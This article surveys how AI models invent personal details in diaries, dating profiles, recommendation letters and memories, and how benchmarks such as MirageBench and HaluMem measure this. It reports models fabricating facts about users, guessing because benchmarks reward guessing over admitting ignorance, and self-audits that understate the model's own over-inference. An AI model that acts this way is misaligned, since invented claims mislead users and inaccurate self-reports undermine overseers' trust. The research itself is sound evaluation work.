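# Invented personal details in first-person text written by AI, and how evaluators detect them

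## What counts as an invented personal detail

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many texts in which "I" is a real person, such as diary entries, memoirs, wedding vows, dating profiles and police reports. Somebody gives the model a few facts about the person, and the model writes a first-person account that often includes more than those facts. An invented personal detail is a claim about the person that the account states as fact and that has no basis in the model's input. Researchers usually treat the problem as a kind of "hallucination", the common name for false or unsupported statements in model output. But claims about someone's private life are harder to check than public facts such as the date of a battle, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what to count as invented.

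Suppose a model receives three records from someone's phone. There is a calendar entry for Saturday 14 June, lunch with Marta. There is a photo dated that day of Marta and the phone's owner on the ferry. And there is a message to a friend, sent on 10 June, with the news that Marta is moving to Porto. The owner asks for a diary entry, and the model writes:

> My sister Marta and I took the ferry on Saturday. Over lunch she told me she was moving to Porto, and I cried the whole way home. We had not spoken since Dad's funeral.

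| Claim | What the records hold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marta and I took the ferry on Saturday | The dated photo | Supported |
| We had lunch that day | The calendar entry | Supported |
| Marta is moving to Porto | The message of 10 June | Supported |
| I learned this from her over lunch | The owner already knew on 10 June | Contradicted |
| Marta is my sister | Nothing | Absent |
| I cried the whole way home | Nothing | Absent |
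| We had not spoken since Dad's funeral | Nothing | Absent |

A claim is supported if the record backs it, contradicted if the record shows it is false, and absent if the record does neither. The sister is an invented relationship, the funeral and the long silence after it are invented events, and the crying is an invented feeling.

The Porto sentence has a different problem. Marta, the lunch and the move are all real, but the specific scene that joins these people, this place, this time and this action is false. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) calls the general pattern "grounded drift", in which real people and settings appear in a scene that the record does not support.

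Even in a case this small, the verdicts take some judgment. The calendar entry shows only that the lunch was planned, but the photo makes it likely that it happened. "She told me she was moving" could mean that Marta repeated something the speaker already knew, in which case the claim is merely absent from the record. Most readers would take it to mean that the speaker first found out then, which the message of 10 June rules out.

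### Absent does not mean false

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related scheme in medicine. The system checks statements about a hospital patient against that patient's health record and labels each one Supported, Not Supported (contradicted, or only partly backed) or Not Addressed. In one machine-written summary, it caught the claim that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. The doctors did intubate the patient, but the notes showed that they did it for a procedure, so the summary made the same kind of mistake as the Porto example.

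The same summary shows how the two negative verdicts can be confused. The system marked vomiting as Not Addressed because the notes did not mention it, but it marked a history of cardiomyopathy as Not Supported, even though the notes did not mention that either. Clinicians doing the same task by hand agreed much less often on the negative verdicts than on Supported.

The best evidence that a detail missing from the record may still be true comes from summaries written by doctors. Many of their statements had no support in the records available for checking. The doctors had talked to patients and read notes from other wards and clinics, while the research dataset held mostly intensive-care notes plus radiology and cardiology reports. A truthful doctor can therefore get the same verdict as a model that invents details. For this reason, Renze calls a scene missing from the record "unproven,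 not false" and reserves "fabricated" for what the record disproves.

Renze also argues that once the record has contradicted some of an account's scenes, a reader has little reason to assume that the unrecorded ones are accurate. This seems right. If the Porto scene is wrong, a reader has less reason to trust the detail "sister".

### What the model had and what the checker has

The supplied evidence is everything about the person that the model received before it wrote. The verification record is whatever the evaluator checks the text against, and it may contain much more. For example, if the model saw only the calendar entry but the evaluator has all three items, and the model writes "we took the ferry", it has invented a detail that happens to be true, as the evaluator can confirm from the photo.

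Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, built this separation into a test called MirageBench. Each of its 150 made-up users has a profile of 15 attributes, but the model sees exactly three facts. For one user these are a software job at a Seattle startup, a rock-climbing trip, and a cat named Pixel who knocked over the coffee. The model then performs tasks such as writing a dating profile or describing the user's home. Every claim in the result gets one of four labels:

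- Grounded claims restate the facts.
- Reasonable claims go one common-sense step beyond them. A user who reports watching anime until 4 a.m. might be a night owl.
- Stereotype claims rest on a group. The software engineer's apartment is said to have a modern, functional design.
- Fabricated claims rest on nothing. From the climbing and the cat, a model concluded that the user wanted to meet someone with a shared passion for adventure.

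Sun and colleagues call the last two kinds together "over-inference". The label depends only on the three facts. The full profile is used for a separate accuracy check, so a claim can be both Fabricated and correct. For example, the software engineer's profile lists science fiction among the hobbies. If a model guessed that the engineer spent an evening reading a science-fiction novel, the guess would be accurate but still count against the model. Sun and colleagues reason that a deployed system never sees the profile, so a match should not count in its favor.

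One drawback of the rule is that it also treats what a request presupposes as over-inference. For example, a request for a weekend itinerary presupposes a trip, but the benchmark still counts the trip. Sun and colleagues accept that their rates for such tasks are upper bounds.

An LLM judge is a language model that labels another model's output. In this case, it reads the claims, the evidence and a set of written rules, then gives a verdict on each claim. Sun and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 label 143,616 claims this way. By comparison, clinicians took 1,618 hours to label 13,290 statements for Chung and colleagues.

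Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. The MirageBench judge and a human annotator chose the same label for 89.8% of 400 claims. Chance would have produced 25% agreement, so the kappa is 0.86.

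### Faithfulness and factuality

Researchers working on automatic summarization named the same distinction years earlier. They call a text faithful if it stays true to its source and factual if it is true of the world. *FaithBench* (2024) gives an example: if a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odorless is factual but unfaithful. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that some work treats the source itself as the fact, which removes the distinction.

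In an early experiment, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, 2020) had annotators compare 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by four neural systems and by BBC journalists. The annotators found material that the article didn't support in 73% to 79% of the systems' summaries and 77% of the journalists'. Judged only on faithfulness to the article, journalists who knew the story looked no better than the software.

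Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true, but found that over 90% of what the machines had added from outside the article was wrong. Those systems were far weaker than current ones, so the 90% figure is out of date. A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) reported in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that much of the added content was true. The results may differ partly because Maynez and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries, while Cao and colleagues looked at single names and entities.

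Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to settle such disputes by making evaluators state their assumptions. In their opening example, a model reads a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no address. People who work on summarization would call this a hallucination, but people who work on general question answering would not. The evaluator must therefore state which world counts as the reference, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and only a false claim makes the output a hallucination.

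Under this rule, with the phone's three records as the reference world, "my sister" in the diary entry counts as unknown, not as a hallucination. Under the rule that Sun and colleagues use, it would be over-inference. Their stricter rule seems better for judging what the model did, because the model had no more reason to write "sister" than "cousin", whatever Marta turns out to be.

### Hallucination or confabulation

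Some researchers would replace the word "hallucination" with "confabulation". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model has no sensory experiences. Confabulation is the clinical term for incorrect narrative details that the speaker does not recognize as incorrect, which patients with dementia or brain injury often produce. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree on the word but limit the comparison to behaviour. Patients and models both fill gaps with something coherent, but they do so by quite different mechanisms.

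The US standards agency NIST lists confabulation among the risks of generative AI in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). NIST uses the term both for false content that a system presents confidently and for output that diverges from the input, so it covers failures of factuality and of faithfulness.

*Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) defines the term as an impulse to work the available information into a self-consistent story, with plausible fiction where details are missing. This bears directly on memoirs and diaries. In three collections of dialogue, responses labelled "hallucinated" scored higher than the others on a measure of how story-like they were. The scores were 0.62 against 0.52 in a collection of responses written by people, but only 0.66 against 0.64 in the one with ChatGPT's hallucinations. The evidence for the storytelling account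 is therefore stronger for people than for chatbots.

Researchers have not agreed on terms, so it helps to check what each author means. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". They keep "hallucination" as the general term and reserve "confabulation" for confident errors that persist however the question is reworded or the sampling settings are changed. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that names a drug's target correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. By Kim and colleagues' definition, this is not a confabulation, because the model sometimes gives the right answer.

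Neither technical sense fits Marta well. Both come from work on questions whose answers a model might have learned in training, and rewording a prompt won't make a model produce a reliable answer about whether a stranger cried on the way home.

### What the first person changes

If a biographer writes that a woman cried all the way home, a reader can ask how the biographer knows. "I cried the whole way home" closes the question, because the speaker was there and perhaps nobody else was. The form also leaves little room for doubt. A biographer can write "probably", but a diarist who writes "I probably cried on Saturday" sounds strange, and so a model that imitates a diary has no natural way to mark a guess. (A chatbot that claims a life of its own is a separate matter, as when a synthetic podcast host from Google's NotebookLM, in *AI-generated podcasts* (2025), swore that something had once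 happened to it, since there is no person whose records could bear the story out.)

Checking is harder too, because most of a private life is never recorded. Renze, who wrote the audit and was the subject of the memoir, had an unusually full record to check against, with two memoirs and 353,000 words of published writing and talks. Even so, Renze could cite no independent source for 114 of the 366 entries. Many of those scenes were surely invented, but some may have been ordinary days that nobody wrote down, and there is no way to tell from the record which are which.

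Feelings are the hardest details to check. The phone has no record of whether its owner cried, and a photo of two people smiling on the ferry would prove little about how they felt on the journey home. An evaluator could ask the owner, and Renze did personally decide a few points that no document could settle. But the owner's memory may be wrong, since Sui and colleagues cite psychiatric research in which healthy people, too, confabulate to some degree when they reconstruct everyday events. An owner who reads the diary entry a year later may no longer be sure whether they cried.

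## Why models fill gaps in what they know about a person

In the diary example, the phone's owner supplied three records, and the model added a sister, a funeral and a tearful journey home. Such additions come partly from the request itself and partly from the way developers train and score models.

### Too few facts for the length

The simplest cause is that the model has too little material. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had people plan personal texts such as wedding vows, then had OpenAI's o4-mini write first drafts from the plans. A plan could be as short as 30 characters, which is the length of "We met in a bakery in Glasgow." The vows had to be about 150 words long. Most people presumably wrote longer plans, but a model given only that sentence would cover it in a sentence or two and have to fill the rest with general sentiment or new detail.

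Models tested on MirageBench also make many claims from little information. The test gives them three facts about each user, but the average response contained about 13 claims about the user, and only about a quarter of all claims restated the facts. Sun and colleagues found that longer responses had higher rates of over-inference, their term for claims based on a stereotype or on nothing. The correlation was 0.59, though they calculated it from labels that the models gave their own claims.

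Longer answers don't explain why some models do worse than others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller Qwen3-8B made almost the same number of claims (12,958 and 12,687), yet Gemini had the lowest over-inference rate of the twelve models and Qwen had the highest. Sun and colleagues also kept the number of facts at three, so MirageBench doesn't measure how fast over-inference falls as a model learns more about someone.

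### Genres that demand specifics

A letter of recommendation has to name achievements, whether or not the writer knows of any. When Sun and colleagues requested one and added "Make it convincing", models that knew only a few casual facts about the user wrote that the user had "demonstrated exceptional leadership" and "mentored junior colleagues". In these letters, 40.4% of the claims had no basis, and only 7.8% were based on a stereotype. The models mostly supplied what such letters usually contain.

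Autobiography makes similar demands. In *GUIDELLM*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a system that interviews a person on 23 topics and turns each session into a chapter. GPT-4 writes the chapter from the conversation, guidance on the topic and a list of events the system extracted from the conversation. The prompt tells GPT-4 to use the details in the conversation and include every listed event. It also asks for "memorable anecdotes, vivid descriptions, and insightful reflections", and for emotional impact that evokes the reader's empathy.

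These instructions can conflict. Suppose the interviewee says only "my father died when I was nine". A vivid chapter needs a setting, such as a hospital corridor or a kitchen, and perhaps an aunt with bad news. The transcript has none of these details, and nothing in the prompt forbids GPT-4 from adding them.

The list of events may contain mistakes too. In one test, a language model played Barack Obama, drawing on the memoir *A Promised Land*. GPT-4 judged whether each event extracted from GuideLLM's interviews related to what the interviewee had said, and the events had a precision of 69.4%. The writing prompt requires every listed event to appear in the chapter, even if it is wrong.

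Duan and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare pairs of chapters by different systems and pick which was more insightful, which was better told and which was more moving. GPT-4 saw only the two chapters, not the interviews, so an invented hospital corridor could help a chapter win without being detected. GuideLLM's prompt and this part of its evaluation therefore both favour vivid detail, but this doesn't show how often GuideLLM invents things.

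### Stereotypes in place of facts

When a model lacks facts about a person, it can draw on what its training text associates with similar people. To study this, Sun and colleagues divided their 150 made-up users into three groups of 50: stereotypical users, who fit common expectations, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga; counter-stereotypical users, who defy them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting; and neutral users, who do neither.

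| Users | Stereotype claims | Fabricated claims | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Counter-stereotypical | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

All twelve models over-inferred less about the counter-stereotypical users than about the stereotypical ones, by 4.0 to 10.5 percentage points. The models never saw the full profiles, so the difference probably comes from the three facts. One counter-stereotypical user, Derek, reveals that a pupil has learned to tie their shoes, that he has knitted his girlfriend a scarf, and that he has just deadlifted 500 pounds. No familiar type fits all three, so a model may have fewer stock details to draw on. The models over-inferred about the neutral users almost as much as about the stereotypical ones, so unusual facts seem to reduce over-inference more than typical facts increase it.

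Stereotypes account for 10.5% of claims on average across models, while pure inventions account for 31.1%. The distinction between the two is the least certain one in the benchmark. Of the judge's 41 disagreements with the human annotator, 13 were over whether an unsupported claim was a stereotype or a pure invention.

### Training that rewards a guess

The standard account of why models guess is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI. It traces false statements to two stages of training.

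In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every sentence in the collection is true. They compare writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and false. The sorting test consists half of valid statements and half of random false ones, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. They then show that

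error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could plausibly produce. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off at the chosen threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small.

If a model has never seen a person's birthday, there is one true date and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is only 1/364. The model can sort true dates from false ones no better than chance, which makes its sorting error rate about one half. The formula then puts its error rate in stating the birthday close to 1 if it always names a date. A model can learn spelling patterns from other words, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's.

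Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appear. What a private person did on a Saturday is a more extreme case, since it almost certainly appears nowhere in the training text. The model can only have learned what people usually do on Saturdays.

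Developers use later training to reduce such errors, but they also choose between models by their benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used all-or-nothing grading, while only one could give any credit for admitting ignorance.

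Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The revised version gives an example from a test of obscure facts. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

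Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining to answer scores 0. A guess that is right with probability p then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and guessing beats declining only above 75% confidence. They tried this on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question.

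The incentive argument explains guessing on factual questions well, but a diary entry isn't a factual question, and the benchmarks in the review don't score diaries. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that the argument is sharper for multiple-choice tests, where even a random guess scores better on average than a blank, than for open-ended writing. Kalai and colleagues discuss biographies only briefly. They suggest counting any response that contains a falsehood as an error, but add that it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods. They also leave out "hidden context", their term for information that a judge could use but the model never received, which for a diary is most of the person's life.

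Developers also often train models on people's choices between pairs of responses, which probably matters more for first-person accounts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Someone comparing two diary entries about a stranger will probably prefer one that describes crying to one that gives three bare facts, even though they can't know whether anyone cried. Kalai and colleagues also make an exception for fiction, where a model should be free to state things that aren't true, and a request for a diary entry can look a lot like a request for fiction.

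Some critics reject the incentive account. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) attributes the problem to the architecture of language models, arguing that a model "has no mechanism for detecting absence of grounding". On this view, a model could learn from better benchmarks to produce the words "I don't know", but it could not identify when they were appropriate.

Later evidence counts against the strong form of this claim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten small open models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before each model wrote anything, they took its score for the most likely opening of an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely opening of a refusal, such as "Don't know". This difference separated the two kinds of question with an average AUROC of 0.81. AUROC here is the probability that a random answerable question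 gets a higher value than a random unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The models therefore had information about whether a question had an answer, but they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to parts of the network that push towards an answer in earlier layers, while the parts that push towards a refusal act later and often too weakly. They tested only questions, so we don't know whether the same happens when a model writes a memoir.

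Changing the reward also seems to help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. It is unclear how much of the guessing comes from incentives and how much from ignorance. Kalai and colleagues identify both causes, but their analysis doesn't separate them empirically, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out.

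OpenAI's remedy also faces a commercial objection. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports an argument by the AI researcher Wei Xing that the remedy may suit systems that run critical business operations, where errors cost more than the extra computing needed to assess uncertainty. Futurism adds that it could alienate users of consumer chatbots. A customer who asks for wedding vows, for example, may not be pleased to get a list of questions instead.

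### Prompts that forbid blanks

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. In personal writing, a model can abstain without refusing the whole task by leaving a gap such as "[where you met]", asking a question, or writing something shorter.

The wedding-vow prompt that Baumler and colleagues used rules out all three. It bans placeholder text, forbids any "additional content or explanation" and sets a length of about 150 words. The researchers wanted participants to spend their time on the draft's style rather than its facts, and the participants had supplied fake details anyway to protect privacy. Because the study measured style, it does not report how often the model invented details. Some police-report software, by contrast, leaves placeholders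 that officers must fill in.

A model told to write wedding vows without placeholders can avoid inventing details by writing only promises, such as "I promise to stand by you," which contain no claims about the past. But such vows would suit any couple. The model lacks the details that would make them personal, and even "you always make me laugh" is a claim about two real people.

MirageBench adds some of this pressure itself by ending the model's instructions in every task with "Be specific and personalized in your responses." Sun and colleagues didn't test a version without that sentence, so their results don't show how much of the over-inference it causes.

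### How often models over-infer

MirageBench, published in August 2026, is the broadest count among the studies discussed here. Of its 150 users, Sun and colleagues wrote 8 by hand, took 70 from an existing dataset and had a language model generate the other 72. Twelve models from seven families each performed six tasks for every user. The judge then sorted the 143,616 resulting claims into the four labels. The main measure is

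over-inference rate = (Stereotype claims + Fabricated claims) / all claims

The rates ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, with a mean of 41.6%. The task affected the rate more than the model did.

| Task | Over-inference | Fabricated | Stereotype | Reasonable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 57.8% | 38.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% | 15.0% |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2% | 40.4% | 7.8% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
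| What stresses the user most | 39.8% | 30.7% | 9.1% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Weekend itinerary | 38.7% | 28.5% | 10.2% | 35.3% | 26.0% |
| Dating profile | 28.5% | 24.0% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Birthday gift | 27.0% | 18.3% | 8.8% | 32.9% | 40.0% |

A model can use a stated hobby to choose a gift, such as a chalk bag for a climber, with little guessing. But it has no information about the climber's home.

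For first-person accounts, the MirageBench figure to quote is the dating profile's 28.5%, not the overall 41.6%, because only the dating profile is clearly in the user's own voice. That rate amounts to about three unsupported claims in a typical profile, and it ranged from 23.2% to 37.6% across models. Part of it comes from the rule that counts even what a request presupposes as over-inference, since a dating profile normally mentions what the person is looking for. MirageBench didn't test diary entries, which could well have a higher rate because they consist mostly of scenes, while a short profile needs few.

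The whole count depends on one judge, Claude Opus 4.7, which Sun and colleagues checked against one human annotator on 400 claims, with equal numbers of each label. The annotator was somewhat stricter, counting 14 claims as over-inference that the judge did not, while the judge counted 6 that the annotator did not. Adjusted to the mix of labels in the full set, the annotator's decisions would give an overall rate of about 46%, compared with the judge's 42%. A second annotator might have been more lenient, and nobody knows how often two people would agree on these labels. The judge also comes from the same company as one of the models it graded, Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate. That rate might be accurate, but Sun and colleagues left a check with a second judge for future work.

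These rates may not hold for the stronger models developers have released since. Of the twelve models, GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, Qwen3-8B from 2025, and most of the others from April to June 2026. Age alone doesn't predict the rate, though, because DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a 2026 model, had the second-highest rate (45.4%), just above GPT-4o-mini.

### Listing inferences and writing freely

In a separate test, Sun and colleagues asked each model to list everything it could reasonably infer from the three facts and to mark each item as stated or inferred. The judge found 0.7% to 4.6% of these items incorrect, on average 38.6 percentage points below the over-inference rate. They conclude that models can identify some inferences as unwarranted when asked, but still make them when writing freely.

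The two figures measure different things, because an over-inferred claim may be right. If a model correctly guessed that the software engineer likes science fiction, the guess would count as over-inference in a dating profile, but presumably not as incorrect in a list. A fair comparison would apply the same four labels to both kinds of text.

The format could still matter a great deal. A list has room for the word "inferred" beside each guess, and a dating profile doesn't.

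### Whether a model can audit its own text

After each task, Sun and colleagues showed the model its own response together with the three facts and had it label its claims. Across the twelve models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it according to the judge. Qwen3-8B reported the least, 13.0%, but the judge found the most in its responses. Kimi K2.5 reported the most, 58.2%, but the judge put it at 43.1%, near the middle.

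The rank correlation between the two sets of rates was −0.60, where 1 means that both measures put the models in the same order and −1 means that they put them in opposite orders. The estimate is very uncertain because there were only twelve models. Its 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, which includes zero, and Sun and colleagues call the finding exploratory.

The result also depends heavily on two models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, which marked most of their own claims as acceptable. Without them, the published rates give a correlation of only about −0.33. The self-audits and the judge counted different claims. GPT-5.5 split its average response into about 34 claims, while the judge found 12. A low self-reported rate therefore seems to be no reason to trust one model over another. Showing that it is a reason for distrust would require data from more models.

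Self-audits are more useful for comparing responses from the same model. Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's audit could identify which of its responses had more over-inference than its median response. The AUROC ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6 Plus, and eight of the twelve models reached at least 0.75. A developer who has already chosen a model could therefore use its self-audits to decide which drafts to check first.

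### When guesses pile up

If software stores a guess from a dating profile as a fact about the user, the guess can affect every later text. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues ran eight rounds of conversation in which each model received a new message from the user and updated its notes. GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed at about 15. For nine of the twelve models, the notes grew nearly steadily, by roughly 5 to 15 attributes per round.

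The five fastest-growing models dropped between 0.4% and 5% of their entries from one round to the next. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4-nano dropped 70% to 82%, so they were mostly replacing their notes rather than adding to them.

The pilot used only two made-up users, and its prompt allowed models to remove earlier entries only when a new message directly contradicted them. Entries therefore accumulated by design, and the absolute numbers mean little. The differences between the twelve models are more informative because all had the same instructions.

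The instruction did allow for contradictions, but the models didn't visibly make use of that. In the second round, GPT-5.5 noted that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". In the seventh, the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time, but the note stayed. Sun and colleagues found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because of something the user said later, although with two users there can't have been many opportunities.

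## How invented details enter a system's memory of its user

By itself, a language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. A memory system is software that stores facts about a user from past conversations and adds them to the model's input later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have one. With a memory system, a detail can be in the model's input and still be invented. When the model wrote "my sister Marta" in the diary example, nothing in its input supported the word "sister". If a memory system had already stored "Marta is the user's sister", the model would have been repeating its input, and the invention would have happened earlier.

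### From a guess to a stored fact

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Marta is moving to Porto and asks where to take her for a farewell dinner. The chatbot replies that it must be hard to see "your sister" go, and suggests some restaurants. The user picks one without correcting "sister".

The memory system then extracts facts from the conversation. Usually a language model writes short statements about the user, and if it ignores who said what, one of them will be "The user's sister Marta is moving to Porto". The system then updates its store by comparing the new statements with the stored ones and adding, changing or deleting entries. If Marta later decides to stay and the system misses this, the old entry stays in the store. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the entries that seem relevant. It may miss the right one or include one about a different Marta. Finally, a model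 answers from those entries and may add details of its own.

A year later the owner asks for a birthday toast, and the model writes, "Marta, I couldn't have wished for a better sister." The model received the stored statement but not the conversation it came from, so it had no way to detect that a chatbot had introduced the word "sister." A mistake at any of the four stages can produce an equally confident sentence, so a reader can't tell from the toast which stage went wrong.

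### What ChatGPT stores

Real memory systems store some unsupported details, though these seem to be a small minority. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues studied 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about users who obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. Only 4% of the memories followed an explicit request to remember something. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each memory with the user's history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported.

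One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored the memory "User likes Nirvana." GPT-4o rated this memory as weakly supported. The user probably does like Nirvana, but they might have been making a playlist for somebody else.

The last two categories add up to 9%, which could be too high or too low. GPT-4o had no access to files that users had uploaded, so some memories it marked as unsupported may have been supported by a file. But the history it checked included older memories as well as the user's messages. If ChatGPT had once stored "sister", that entry could have counted as support for a later one.

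Dash and colleagues also see signs that old memories shape new ones. On average, 63% of a memory's words appeared in the user's messages from the same conversation, and 84% appeared in the full history with its stored memories. But a longer text will contain more of the words anyway, so this is weak evidence.

### A test with planted falsehoods

Researchers rarely know the truth about real users, so the most detailed test of memory errors uses made-up ones. The benchmark *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, late 2025, revised January 2026) has 20 synthetic users whose jobs, health, friendships and tastes change over their life histories. It contains about 30,000 exchanges with an assistant, based on these histories.

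The conversations come with 14,948 annotated "memory points". Of these, 9,116 concern the user's persona (identity, habits and tastes), 4,550 events and 1,282 relationships. People checked a sample covering more than half the sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

The total includes 2,648 distractors, which are false details that resemble true ones, such as "your sister". The assistant mentions them, but the user never confirms them. In a similar example, the assistant says that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and mentions Linda and Joseph, but the memory system still stores Mark.

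After each session, GPT-4o compares what the system has stored with the annotations. Two of the measures bear directly on invention:

memory accuracy = sum of the scores of all stored items / number of stored items

false-memory resistance = distractors the system did not store / all distractors

A stored item scores 1 if it is fully supported, 0.5 if partly supported and 0 if unsupported. For example, if a system stores ten items, of which seven are fully supported, two partly supported and one unsupported, its memory accuracy is 0.8. If the conversations contained five distractors and the system stored two of them, its resistance is 0.6.

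Memory accuracy alone can miss the invented sister. GPT-4o's instructions allow it to accept support from anywhere in the dialogue, including the assistant's turns, so it could rate "Marta is the user's sister" as fully supported because the assistant said it. False-memory resistance is the only measure designed to catch this error.

### Remembering more, resisting less

Chen and colleagues tested six memory systems. In the table, recall is the share of genuine memory points that a system stored, and the last column is the share of questions about the user that it answered falsely.

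| System | Recall | Memory accuracy | False-memory resistance | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 15.2% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 19.3% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 19.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 22.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 30.0% |
| Zep | – | – | – | 21.9% |

Zep has no function for listing everything it stored from a session, so the first three measures are missing.

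MemOS stored the most genuine memories but resisted the fewest distractors, while Memobase did the reverse. A system can score high on resistance by storing little, and one that stored nothing would score 100%, so it is more informative to compare how much each system stored of both kinds. MemOS stored 74% of the genuine memories and 55% of the distractors, Mem0 stored 43% of both, and Memobase stored 15% of the genuine memories and 19% of the distractors. Apart from MemOS, the systems hardly distinguished what the user had said from what the assistant had made up. This comparison is rough, because recall seems to count only memories stored in full, while a partly stored distractor may count as stored.

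Despite its caution, Memobase had the highest rate of false answers, presumably because the answering model, GPT-4o, guessed when the store held nothing useful. The prompts may have encouraged guessing. They came from the memory systems' own code, called for a specific answer of fewer than five or six words, and included no instructions for cases where the memories contained no answer.

The rate of false answers includes any answer that contradicts the reference, so it counts outdated facts as well as inventions. Every system was weak at updating, missing between 37% and 94% of the changes in users' lives. The systems made wrong updates in fewer than 2% of cases, but Chen and colleagues warn that this low rate isn't reassuring, because most changes never reached the updating stage.

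The results also differ by type of memory:

| System | Events | Persona | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 63.4% | 59.8% | 62.4% |
| Mem0-Graph | 30.0% | 33.7% | 26.6% |
| Mem0 | 29.7% | 33.7% | 27.8% |
| Supermemory | 28.7% | 32.1% | 20.7% |
| Memobase | 5.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Relationships were the hardest type of fact to capture for three of the five systems. These figures leave out the distractors, so they measure which facts the systems captured, not which falsehoods they accepted. They don't establish whether an invented sister gets into memory more easily than an invented holiday.

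In a longer version of the test, Chen and colleagues added unrelated questions about general knowledge and mathematics to the conversations, up to about a million tokens (word fragments) per user. Mem0's resistance rose to 87.7%, but only because it stored almost nothing (its recall was 3.2%). MemOS stored even more than before, with a recall of 81.9%, and its resistance fell to 28.9%.

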